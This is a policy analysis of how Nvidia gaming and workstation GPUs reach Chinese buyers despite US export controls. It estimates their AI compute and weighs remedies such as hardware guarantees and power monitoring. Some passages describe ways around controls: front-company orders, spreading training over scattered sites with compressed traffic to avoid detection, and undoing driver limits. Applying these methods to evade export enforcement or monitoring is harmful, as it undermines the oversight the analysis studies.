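The RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX Pro 5500 compete for the same silicon, so buyers can't turn to gaming cards as a separate supply. TechRadar calculates that Nvidia gets 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price for that silicon in a Chinese bulk order, which gives the company little reason to use it in gaming cards while those orders go unfilled. Nvidia denies a report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that it stopped making the RTX 5090.

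The shortage has pushed up prices. TweakTown listed one premium model of the RTX 5090 at about $3,900 in April 2026. By October, Tom's Hardware could find the card at only three resellers, for no less than $7,199, about 3.6 times its launch price. At that price, matching one B300 in peak 4-bit speed would take nine RTX 5090s, which would cost about $87,000 with their computers and three years of electricity, compared with about $79,000 for the B300 and its electricity. The gaming cards are therefore no longer cheaper for anyone who can buy a B300 legally, but they still are in China because accelerators cost so much more on the black market.

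The same has happened with workstation cards. In September 2025, large Chinese companies thought the RTX Pro 6000D was too expensive for its performance and hoped the US government would soon let them buy something better. A year later, they had largely given up that hope, Nvidia had stopped making the card, and its market price in China had doubled.

Sellers' checks on their customers are a weaker obstacle. Exporters of restricted chips are supposed to trace them to the final user, but C4ADS found gaps in enforcement, especially with middlemen. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won contracts since 2022 from blacklisted or military-linked institutions, including a unit of the Chinese army. The records do not show that every contract included Nvidia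 products. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive chips. If so, being on the list does not show that Nvidia has vetted a seller. With cards that need no licence, a distributor has even less reason to ask how a customer will use a large order, unless the distributor knows of a military or other forbidden use.

Washington could also tighten the rules. World Journal's *中企傳改搶Nvidia桌上型電腦晶片訓練AI 下單逾1,000萬顆* suggests that Congress may scrutinize the RTX Pro 5500 if members come to see it as a way around the controls.

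Beijing's policy is the more immediate uncertainty. The government wants companies to buy Chinese chips, but those are scarce. In September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, China's internet regulator told leading firms to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. Yet the card was among the main models that Chinese companies bought in 2026, so either the regulator relented or the firms got around the instruction.

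Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Beijing may not let companies buy the RTX Pro 5500 in bulk, and Nvidia has put its 256-card rack on hold until the US and Chinese governments give it further guidance. Chinese regulators have been asking technology companies whether they really need the card, and an executive at one of them told the *Financial Times* that the honest answer would be yes.

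## How much AI and military capability consumer hardware could supply

In theory, the million gaming and workstation cards that Chinese technology companies bought in 2026 could train a model the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But even if all were RTX 5090s, their combined peak speed would equal that of only about 420,000 H100s. Chinese developers probably get more computing power than that from smuggled accelerators, and at least twice as much from Chinese-made chips or from data centres abroad. Many military uses need far less computing power.

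### The IAPS simulation

IAPS tried to forecast what bulk purchases of gaming cards could achieve, at a time when GPT-5 was still OpenAI's next model. Its researchers simulated a Chinese "stockpiler" that buys as many high-end gaming cards as it can until 2035. They also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to judge how much speed the cards would lose on large jobs. The simulation has three scenarios:

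- In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if US controls on Chinese chip-making largely succeed and policy on gaming cards stays about the same.
- In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably make the Bureau of Industry and Security respond, and treated it as an upper bound.
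- In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler has less access to the legal market and has to get some of its cards through illicit trade.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions, within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. At the time, developers typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs. IAPS expected those GPUs to stay three to five times as fast as gaming cards at training large models.

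On these assumptions, the stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing power as IAPS expected for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers, and it would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS forecast from Chinese-made AI chips. IAPS therefore thought that whether anyone made the effort would depend largely on the supply of Chinese chips.

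### How the forecast has fared

Chinese companies bought more cards in 2026 alone than the low end of IAPS's ten-year range. Most were probably workstation cards, which IAPS did not simulate, and they went to competing companies instead of a single stockpiler. The purchases still suggest that IAPS was right about the demand for such hardware and may have underestimated how fast it would grow.

Its prediction about the American response has not come true so far. The November 2026 rule did not restrict cards below the chip limit, despite reports of a million purchases and much larger orders. The Chinese government did more to restrict gaming cards by banning the RTX 5090D V2. IAPS's scenarios differ in the stockpiler's spending and market access, but none includes a Chinese ban on the cards.

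IAPS also expected companies to have little reason to use gaming cards once China made many more AI chips of its own. Chinese production more than doubled in 2026, according to UDN, but demand grew faster, so companies bought both. Downing reports that demand could more than double again in 2027.

IAPS was roughly right that Chinese AI chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 0.34 of an H100 and the newer 910C at 0.77. The RTX 5090 gaming card is 0.42 on the same measure.

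The IAPS speed forecast looks too favourable to gaming cards. IAPS expected a fivefold gap in 2035, but Nvidia's B300 already has six times the 8-bit speed of the RTX 5090. Peak speed is not the same as training speed, but the B300 has even larger advantages in memory and links between chips, so its lead in training a large model is unlikely to be smaller.

### A GPT-4-sized run on gaming cards

OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the figure at around 10²⁵ FLOP, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of GPUs at about 25,000. If these were A100s, which can each do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, they would have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation.

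The number of cards needed to repeat such a run is

cards = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds).

An RTX 5090 has a peak speed of 209.5 trillion FLOP/s in the arithmetic normally used for training. At 30 per cent utilisation, one card would do about 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 37,000 cards. They would draw up to 21 megawatts, not counting the computers they are installed in or cooling. The same run would need about 7,800 H100s, which would draw up to 5.5 megawatts.

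At their launch price, 37,000 RTX 5090s would cost $74 million, far less than the $195 million to $312 million for the H100s. At the $7,199 that resellers were asking in October 2026, the 5090s would cost $265 million, and the buyer would still need computers to put them in.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. The table gives the number of chips needed for a 100-day run, for a GPT-4-sized model and for one that takes 25 times as much computing.

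| Utilisation | RTX 5090s, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | H100s, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | RTX 5090s, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27,600 | 5,800 | 691,000 | 146,000 |
| 30% | 36,800 | 7,800 | 921,000 | 195,000 |
| 20% | 55,200 | 11,700 | 1.4 million | 292,000 |
| 10% | 110,500 | 23,400 | 2.8 million | 585,000 |

Comparing the two chips at the same utilisation favours the gaming cards. Nvidia reached 42 per cent on H100s with a 340-billion-parameter model, while Pluralis reached 24 per cent on mixed cards with a model about one-fortieth the size. If the H100s ran at 40 per cent and the RTX 5090s at 20 per cent, a buyer would need more than nine gaming cards to replace each H100. Nobody has published a training run the size of GPT-4's on gaming cards, so even 20 per cent is a guess.

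If Nvidia slowed all of the 5090D's AI arithmetic equally, a Chinese buyer restricted to this slower card would need more of them, about 52,000 at 30 per cent utilisation. This is about twice the number you would calculate from the card's export score, which is not based on arithmetic with 32-bit running totals. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as in the LLMQ experiments, could bring the number back down.

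The larger run is five times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the US government treated as the frontier in its January 2025 rule. It would take nearly all of the million cards at 30 per cent utilisation, even if every one were an RTX 5090 and a single company owned them all. The cards would draw 530 megawatts, and one would break down about every three minutes at the failure rate Meta recorded for its H100s. An owner with only 37,000 cards would need just under seven years to do the same computation, and the result would be badly out of date by then.

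The arithmetic supports IAPS's conclusion that a stockpile could reproduce GPT-4 but not match the frontier. With 300,000 RTX 5090s, the GPT-4-sized run would take 12 days at 30 per cent utilisation. But reproducing GPT-4 is a much smaller achievement now than when IAPS wrote, because anyone can download better open models. Few buyers would have a reason to repeat that run.

### What the million cards add up to

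Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both calculate H100-equivalents from dense 8-bit speed. By that measure, a million RTX 5090s would equal about 420,000 H100s. A card below the US chip limit of 4,800 can equal at most about 30 per cent of an H100, so a million of them would equal at most 303,000 H100s. Most of the cards were probably workstation cards designed to stay below the limit, so the true peak figure is more likely to be under 303,000 than over it.

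The total is lower for training. A million RTX 5090s equal about 212,000 H100s in the arithmetic usually used for training. If they lost as much efficiency as the cards in Pluralis's run, they would do the work of about 133,000 H100s in a conventional cluster. A reasonable range is 130,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents, though the cards could fall below that on a very large model.

Counting chips in H100 equivalents understates how useful some of them are for running finished models (inference). Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users because it reads its memory so quickly. A workstation card that reads 1,398 gigabytes per second has about 42 per cent of an H100's memory bandwidth, which is a larger fraction than it has of an H100's arithmetic speed. Chinese companies want these cards mainly for inference, so they may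 get more out of them than peak arithmetic speed suggests.

### Smuggling, licences, Chinese chips and rental

The table compares the cards with the other ways Chinese companies get computing power. The figures cover different periods, and only some are for chips that have reached users.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming and workstation cards | 130,000 to 420,000 | 2026 | Conversion of the reported million cards |
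| Smuggled accelerators | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Legal imports of accelerators | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | Since 2020, before the H200 sales | ChinaTalk |
| Approved H200 and MI325X exports | 0.9 to 1.2 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | Conversion of US licence data |
| Chinese-made AI chips | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | Cumulative | ChinaTalk |
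| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | In use or available | ChinaTalk |

ChinaTalk's total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, using its own lower estimate of 452,000 for smuggling. The total excludes gaming and workstation cards. Adding the million cards would raise it by 5 to 15 per cent.

The smuggling figures are uncertain because nobody knows how much of the trade is detected. Epoch AI combined an estimate of chips that left legitimate supply chains with an estimate of chips on sale in China. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, though most of these allegations have not been proven in court. Epoch AI then assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion had been detected. Its result is close to ChinaTalk's, but both drew on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think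 tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Smugglers can get more computing power from each shipment by choosing accelerators over gaming cards. ChinaTalk counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s, which is as much peak arithmetic as six RTX 5090s, and the B200 also has far better memory and links to other chips.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The data came from a House of Representatives committee, which listed several of the largest orders as "not shipped". In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that very few chips had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

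AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China and then stopped shipping them. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips, probably fewer H100-equivalents than the million cards. Downing relays a report that another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure unless other companies bought them first.

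Licensed chip sales would matter far more than gaming cards if both governments allowed them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

Chinese production is a steadier source. Huawei expects to make 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about a million between them, and Cambricon 300,000. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, these add up to between 0.75 and 1.45 million H100-equivalents, depending on which models Huawei makes. The million Nvidia cards would supply at most 303,000 H100-equivalents, which is between a fifth and two-fifths of that total. This is at or above the share that IAPS predicted for a stockpile of gaming cards, mainly because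 of the workstation cards.

The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even two million Huawei chips in 2026 would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's production. The main obstacle to higher output is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Gaming and workstation cards use ordinary graphics memory, so they can add to China's supply of computing power despite this shortage.

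Rental is probably the largest route and the hardest to measure. Tencent alone has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle, according to Downing. Most overseas data centres that Chinese companies use run chips like the B300, which those companies cannot legally import. These chips are much better suited to training large models than anything a buyer could build from gaming cards.

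The November 2026 rule threatens this route. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia suspended some orders from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia ten days after the government released the rule.

Consumer hardware is a minor source of computing power for training leading models. Every 100,000 RTX 5090s would add at most 42,000 H100-equivalents, and the cards are scarce. Workstation cards could become a major source. If China received 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s by the end of 2027, they would add at most 212,000 H100-equivalents. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia could make at most 3 million of these cards in 2027. If China received all of them, they would add at most about 909,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips. That would require Nvidia to sell none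 elsewhere and both governments to allow the sales.

### Uses that need far fewer chips

A few hundred cards can process a large amount of text for a buyer who only wants to run an existing model. Three RTX 5090s can hold a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, so 300 cards can hold 100 copies. At 40 per cent utilisation, each copy could process at least 2,400 input tokens per second, for a total of about 20 billion a day. An intelligence agency could use such a system to sort intercepted messages or summarise documents. The cards would draw about 170 kilowatts and have a combined TPP of 2 million, a sixth of the threshold in the November rule.

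Adapting a model also takes little computing power compared with creating it. Suppose an army adjusts all the parameters of the same model using 100 million tokens of its own manuals and reports. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/240,000 of the EU's threshold for a training run. Thirty-five RTX 5090s, just enough to hold the model during training, would need about five hours at 30 per cent utilisation.

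In both cases, the buyer depends on a model that someone else trained, probably on accelerators. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone whose hardware has enough memory can run it, and a limit on chips does not undo the release. Developers often do not publish the most capable models, so a buyer with only gaming cards may have to settle for a weaker one. An organisation that wants to serve millions of users, or run thousands of AI agents all day, needs far more than 300 cards.

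Some drone software takes even less computing. To train a program that finds vehicles in aerial video, a developer might use 100,000 labelled pictures and go through the whole set 100 times. If each picture takes 300 billion operations per pass, training takes 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could do in about 13 hours at 30 per cent utilisation. The developer might have to repeat this dozens of times to get a good result, but could still do it with a few gaming PCs. Collecting and labelling pictures from a real battlefield would probably be harder than the training.

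Nuclear weapons simulation is more demanding because it often needs 64-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do slowly. Even so, about 625 RTX 5090s have a combined peak 64-bit speed of a thousand trillion FLOP/s, the speed that the Roadrunner supercomputer sustained when Los Alamos used it to study how nuclear weapons decay. Between 15 and 30 H100s have the same peak. A real simulation would run well below peak on the gaming cards because its parts have to exchange results constantly. Programmers would also have to divide the simulation so that each card's share fits in 32 gigabytes of memory.

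Designing a basic nuclear weapon takes much less computing power than Roadrunner had. Goodman and colleagues estimated in 1995 that it takes less than about 5,000 MTOPS, and one RTX 5090 does 64-bit arithmetic roughly 300 times faster. The obstacles for a new nuclear state are fissile material, engineering and test data, so taking away its gaming cards would make little difference.

Political arguments about chips often blur these differences in scale. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that two Democratic members of Congress, in a letter opposing sales of the H200, quoted the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications". That may be true of some applications, but an army does not necessarily need H200s, or thousands of them, for all its AI work.

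Small users also have less need for consumer hardware. A laboratory that wants the computing power of a few dozen H100s can try to buy the H100s themselves, and C4ADS found universities doing this in even smaller quantities. More than 30 per cent of the chips that the US government approved for China were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. Gaming cards give such buyers a cheap fallback that is easier to get without attracting attention.

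A limit designed for frontier training can miss all of these uses because it is based on the assumption that danger grows with the size of the training run. Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept much of this gap in *Part III* of a study of hardware that could verify how AI chips are used. They expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unmonitored computing power, and they think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, because the most powerful models are likely to be the greatest source of international risk and secretly training one takes many chips. But they also point out that someone who wants to break rules on adapting or using a model may need to tamper with only a few chips.

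## How the gap could be narrowed, and at what cost

The US government could close most of the gap by lowering its chip limit until it covered every good gaming card, but it has shown little sign of wanting to. On the day the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on data centres in November 2026, President Trump said that selling chips below the most advanced level "is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Most proposed remedies are narrower, and each misses some buyers.

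### Refusing exceptions to risky buyers and cards

IAPS recommended that the bureau refuse the licence exception for gaming cards to companies on the Entity List and to firms closely tied to them by ownership or partnership. It also proposed refusing the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs, and requiring exporters to check their customers before using it.

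These measures would affect only cards that need the exception, such as the RTX 5090, and not the RTX 5090D, which scores just under the limit. Stricter refusals would give Nvidia another reason to design cards that score 4,700.

Many listed companies already need a licence for any American graphics card, so the controls are weaker on their subsidiaries. In September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listed company's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. Listed owners' shares are added together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 20 per cent, the firm faces the strictest restrictions that apply to either owner. Where those restrictions cover all American goods, they would cover the RTX 5090D.

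However, the government suspended the rule in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own limits on exports of rare earth minerals. Even if the rule returns, it would not cover a firm that is 49 per cent owned by listed parties, and a reseller with no listed owner could still buy cards and pass them on.

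### Replacing the "designed or marketed" test

Under a purely technical test, whether a chip needs a licence would no longer depend on how its manufacturer markets it. The simplest version would apply the limits for data-centre chips to all chips. The RTX 5090D would then need a licence, because its performance density of 6.3 is above the cut-off of 5.92.

Many ordinary products would also exceed the limit, even though the rule is meant for AI clusters. The RTX 4070 Ti, a much weaker gaming card, has a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of about 8.7. The PlayStation 5 Pro games console has a TPP of about 2,400, so its chip would exceed the limit if it is smaller than about 405 square millimetres.

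*A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that the chip controls also applied to some central processors already. These are the main chips in ordinary computers, and the bureau may not have intended to cover them. Three Tachyum processors appeared to need a full licence, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to qualify for the exception.

IAPS therefore advised the bureau to keep the consumer exemption for now and look for a technical replacement. It thought it was very hard to write a precise definition that chip designers could not get around, and it knew of no adequate proposal. Nvidia's later products support this caution, since several fall just under a published or reported limit.

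A limit on memory size might better separate workstation cards from gaming cards, since the RTX Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes and the RTX 5090 has 32. It would restrict the cards that Chinese companies want most without affecting gamers. But Chinese workshops already double the memory of some gaming cards, so buyers could get around part of the limit after import.

### Counting the whole purchase or site

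The November 2026 rule adds up the computing power that a data centre abroad provides to restricted customers, but probably counts only controlled chips. If the bureau extended the count to every GPU, a data centre could offer Chinese companies no more than 2,526 RTX 5090Ds without a licence.

The rule requires permission for a change of use after delivery, which would suit goods that people buy first and link together later. Exporters must warn buyers about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

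For cards going to China itself, the government would have to count them at the point of sale, much as Japan did when it limited the value of PlayStation 2 exports. A cap of 100 cards per buyer would block a single order for 20,000, the number Tansun Technology agreed to buy, but not 200 orders of 100 cards from different front companies. An exporter that supplies a wholesaler may also never learn who the final buyers are.

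A count like this would also affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A chain of internet cafés with 2,600 gaming PCs would have more than 12 million TPP if each PC contained an RTX 5090D. The bureau could exempt gaming, as it exempted recommender systems, but then an AI company would have a reason to pose as a café chain. Checking such claims takes staff, and IAPS described the bureau as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools. IAPS urged Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to the $223 million the bureau had requested for 2025.

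### What manufacturers could do

Nvidia already sets conditions for buyers of its accelerators. It will not sell to customers who rent out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. This can work when Nvidia knows the customer and the customer wants to buy again. Gaming cards reach their owners through wholesalers and shops, so Nvidia would have to rely on distributors to check buyers. IAPS asked manufacturers not to supply a distributor if there was a reasonable risk that the cards would end up in a data centre.

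IAPS also proposed that manufacturers void the warranty on gaming cards suspected of being used in data centres in countries of concern, and refuse support to the owners. A company that has moved the chips onto new circuit boards has probably lost its warranty already. Other owners could buy spares. If 5 per cent of the cards failed, an owner of 10,000 would need 500 more, which adds only 5 per cent to the cost. Withholding software updates would do the owners more harm, but Nvidia would have to block a few companies from downloads it offers to millions of gamers.

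Limits built into a card work without anyone needing to know who the buyer is. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a restriction that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver that lacked the restriction. By mid-2022, miners had software that restored the full speed of most restricted cards.

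Nvidia also sold separate cards for miners and made them poor at other work. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested whether AI users could reuse one of these cards, the CMP 170HX. It has the same chip design as the A100 accelerator, but with 70 processing blocks instead of 108. Unmodified, it did only 0.39 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 1/32 of its theoretical speed. A software workaround raised this to about 6.2 trillion, roughly half the theoretical speed.

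The card did fairly well with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters. It generated text at 39 to 78 per cent of the speed Xing expected, helped by its memory bandwidth. Nvidia had left the bandwidth intact because mining needs it. The card processed prompts at no more than 45 per cent of the expected speed, probably because the software could not use the tensor cores. Xing knew of no way to restore the card's 64-bit speed. It had only 8 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model.

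Xing's tests cover one type of card, but they fit with Tiny Corp's success in re-enabling direct transfer on the RTX 4090. Users can often undo a software restriction but cannot add circuits that a chip lacks, so the most durable limit is a physical one on something that AI clusters need and games do not, such as fast links between cards. Nvidia has already left NVLink off its latest gaming cards. Slowing the arithmetic is less selective, because many games use the same tensor cores to sharpen images.

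*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a gentler option, a small tax on consumer chips that run any software or have fast networking. The tax would encourage manufacturers to sell more devices like today's consoles, which are hard to use for anything but games. Sony's removal of Linux support from the PlayStation 3 shows that such a restriction can stop people from building new clusters, but it also stops legitimate research like Khanna's black-hole simulations. A similar lock on gaming PCs would affect students who learn AI on them.

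### Finding a large cluster, and a scattered one

Investigators may notice a large cluster while its owner is still buying the cards. Aarne and Petrie argue that a stockpiler becomes more obvious as its share of all purchases grows. They suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. Events in 2026 partly support the argument about stockpilers, since journalists learned of the million-card purchases within the year. But Aarne and Petrie also thought major companies were not exploiting the low cost of consumer GPUs, and Chinese companies have since bought gaming and workstation cards in bulk.

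Once the cards are running, their electricity use is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for detecting large sites. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Ten thousand RTX 5090s at full power would use 138,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and infrared cameras could pick up the heat from a hall holding them all. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Depending on how the government defines a GPU, these disclosures could reveal halls of permitted cards that the US rule does not count.

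High power use does not prove that a site is training AI, because climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. If a data centre cooperates, software can also examine its network traffic and chip activity, and one set of programs recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 sites were training AI, and the software were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of site, it would flag 95 of the 100, along with 495 sites that were not training AI. The software might do worse against an owner who disguises the work, but nobody has tested this systematically.

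An owner could spread the same 10,000 cards over 100 sites. Each site would draw about 58 kilowatts, no more than many small businesses do. But training would be slower. If each site trained its own copy of a model with 70 billion parameters and exchanged data with the others every 500 steps over a 1-gigabit connection, the cards would work for about 33 minutes, then wait 37 minutes for the exchange. The 100 copies would also learn less from the same amount of computing than a single copy would.

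The exchanges could reveal the cluster. Each site would upload about 5.7 terabytes a day, in bursts at the same times as the other 99 sites, and an internet provider might notice the pattern. Compressing the data a hundredfold would remove nearly all the waiting and cut each site's uploads to about 120 gigabytes a day, which would be much less conspicuous.

Scattered sites that only run finished models do not need these exchanges if each site can hold the whole model. Their owner loses little speed and leaves investigators few signs to look for.

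### Controls on the chip and in treaties

Some researchers want chips to enforce limits themselves or prove that their owners obey them. Ansari rates location checks as feasible in the near term. In these checks, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times its reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough chips would have it.

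Another proposal would limit chips to exchanging less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside an approved group. This would slow gaming cards that exchange data inside one computer, but it would hardly affect separate computers on home networks, because those networks usually carry only 0.125 to 1.25 gigabytes per second.

Aarne and Petrie favour adding a guarantee processor, a secure component that can verify how an AI chip is used or block forbidden uses. They would probably exempt consumer cards, provided governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. They argue mainly that governments could not recall the cards people already own, so restricting new ones would do little to stop malicious users. They also expect the restrictions to be expensive to administer and to harm trade and access to computing.

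They add that people with a few consumer cards would be unlikely to get hold of powerful models, because guarantee processors would protect the models' parameters. This argument is weaker because it does not apply to models whose developers publish the parameters, as Tencent and DeepSeek have done.

A treaty would also have to set the size above which owners must register a cluster. Aarne and Petrie leave that number to negotiators. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents, for example, would equal 38 RTX 5090s by peak 8-bit speed, or about 75 by the arithmetic normally used for training. A university computer room could exceed the lower figure. But if the treaty exempted all consumer cards, a warehouse with 10,000 of them would be exempt too. Negotiators could avoid both problems by exempting individual cards and small groups while counting large clusters of any hardware.

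Such a text would be hard to write. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications as an unsolved problem. It also warns that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on people who use chips for legitimate purposes. Ansari adds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least developed.

### Who bears the cost

Nvidia has complained that the controls cover gaming products almost five years old. This seems slightly exaggerated, since its oldest gaming card above the chip limit appears to be the RTX 4090, released in October 2022. But a fixed limit does cover more ordinary products as technology improves. The RTX 5080 scores about 3,600, and if gaming cards keep doubling in speed every 2.8 years, its successor will probably exceed the limit of 4,800. The government could raise the limit to spare gamers, as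 it did for computers in the 1990s, but this would also let Chinese AI developers buy better cards.

Much of the direct burden falls on Chinese gamers, who get slower cards or pay grey-market prices. Manufacturers also have a lot to lose. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that China's gaming hardware market was worth about $33 billion in 2023, and they expect companies to keep designing products just below whatever limit applies.

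Broad bans can also encourage foreign companies to design American parts out of their products, according to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. But US restraint would not necessarily prevent this, since Beijing itself banned the RTX 5090D V2.

Gamers outside China might benefit from some restrictions. The RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX 5090 use the same silicon, so blocking sales of the workstation card to China could leave more of it for gaming cards. But Nvidia might just as well sell the workstation cards elsewhere.

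### Are limits on hardware futile?

Gupta and colleagues argue that better software is making hardware controls futile. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on H20s when it could still buy them without a licence. Tencent used a mixture of experts to reduce the computing needed and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32-bit numbers throughout. Gupta and colleagues would rather the government identify harmful uses of AI and test how well models trained on limited hardware work for those purposes.

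The Tencent case is weak evidence that hardware no longer matters, and it does not show that software could make gaming cards perform as well as the H20. The H20 is a data-centre accelerator with 96 gigabytes of memory and fast links to other chips. The US limit at the time did not measure these strengths, so the case shows a flaw in the limit.

Aarne and Petrie reply that better software also helps developers who have more chips. If a new method halves the computing needed for a model, a developer with ten times as many chips can use it to train an even better one. This is a good argument that developers with more chips will stay ahead, but it is less reassuring when a dangerous ability that once took 10,000 cards now takes 5,000. Aarne and Petrie predict that the leading developers will use their stronger models to improve defences.

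Defenders of the controls need to show only that the controls slow China, not that they stop it completely. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, argues that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much faster with full access to American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem" for his company, but that chip bans had. He is not neutral, since he would like the bans lifted, but the high black-market prices of accelerators in China support his claim.

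The evidence on training the largest models favours defenders of the limits. The million gaming and workstation cards bought in 2026 added little to China's total computing power, and no published training run shows that gaming cards can replace accelerators for models that large.

Gupta and colleagues' claim that buyers and manufacturers keep finding ways around each limit is better supported. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie wrote that the October 2023 limits seemed to cover the relevant chips, and that smuggling had replaced legal circumvention. But by late 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, which comply with the rules, although Nvidia had not yet delivered them in bulk. C4ADS was still finding active smuggling routes in September 2026.

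Higher costs also matter little to a buyer with modest needs. An intelligence agency could process about 20 billion tokens a day with 300 RTX 5090s, which would cost $2.2 million even at the inflated price of $7,199 each.
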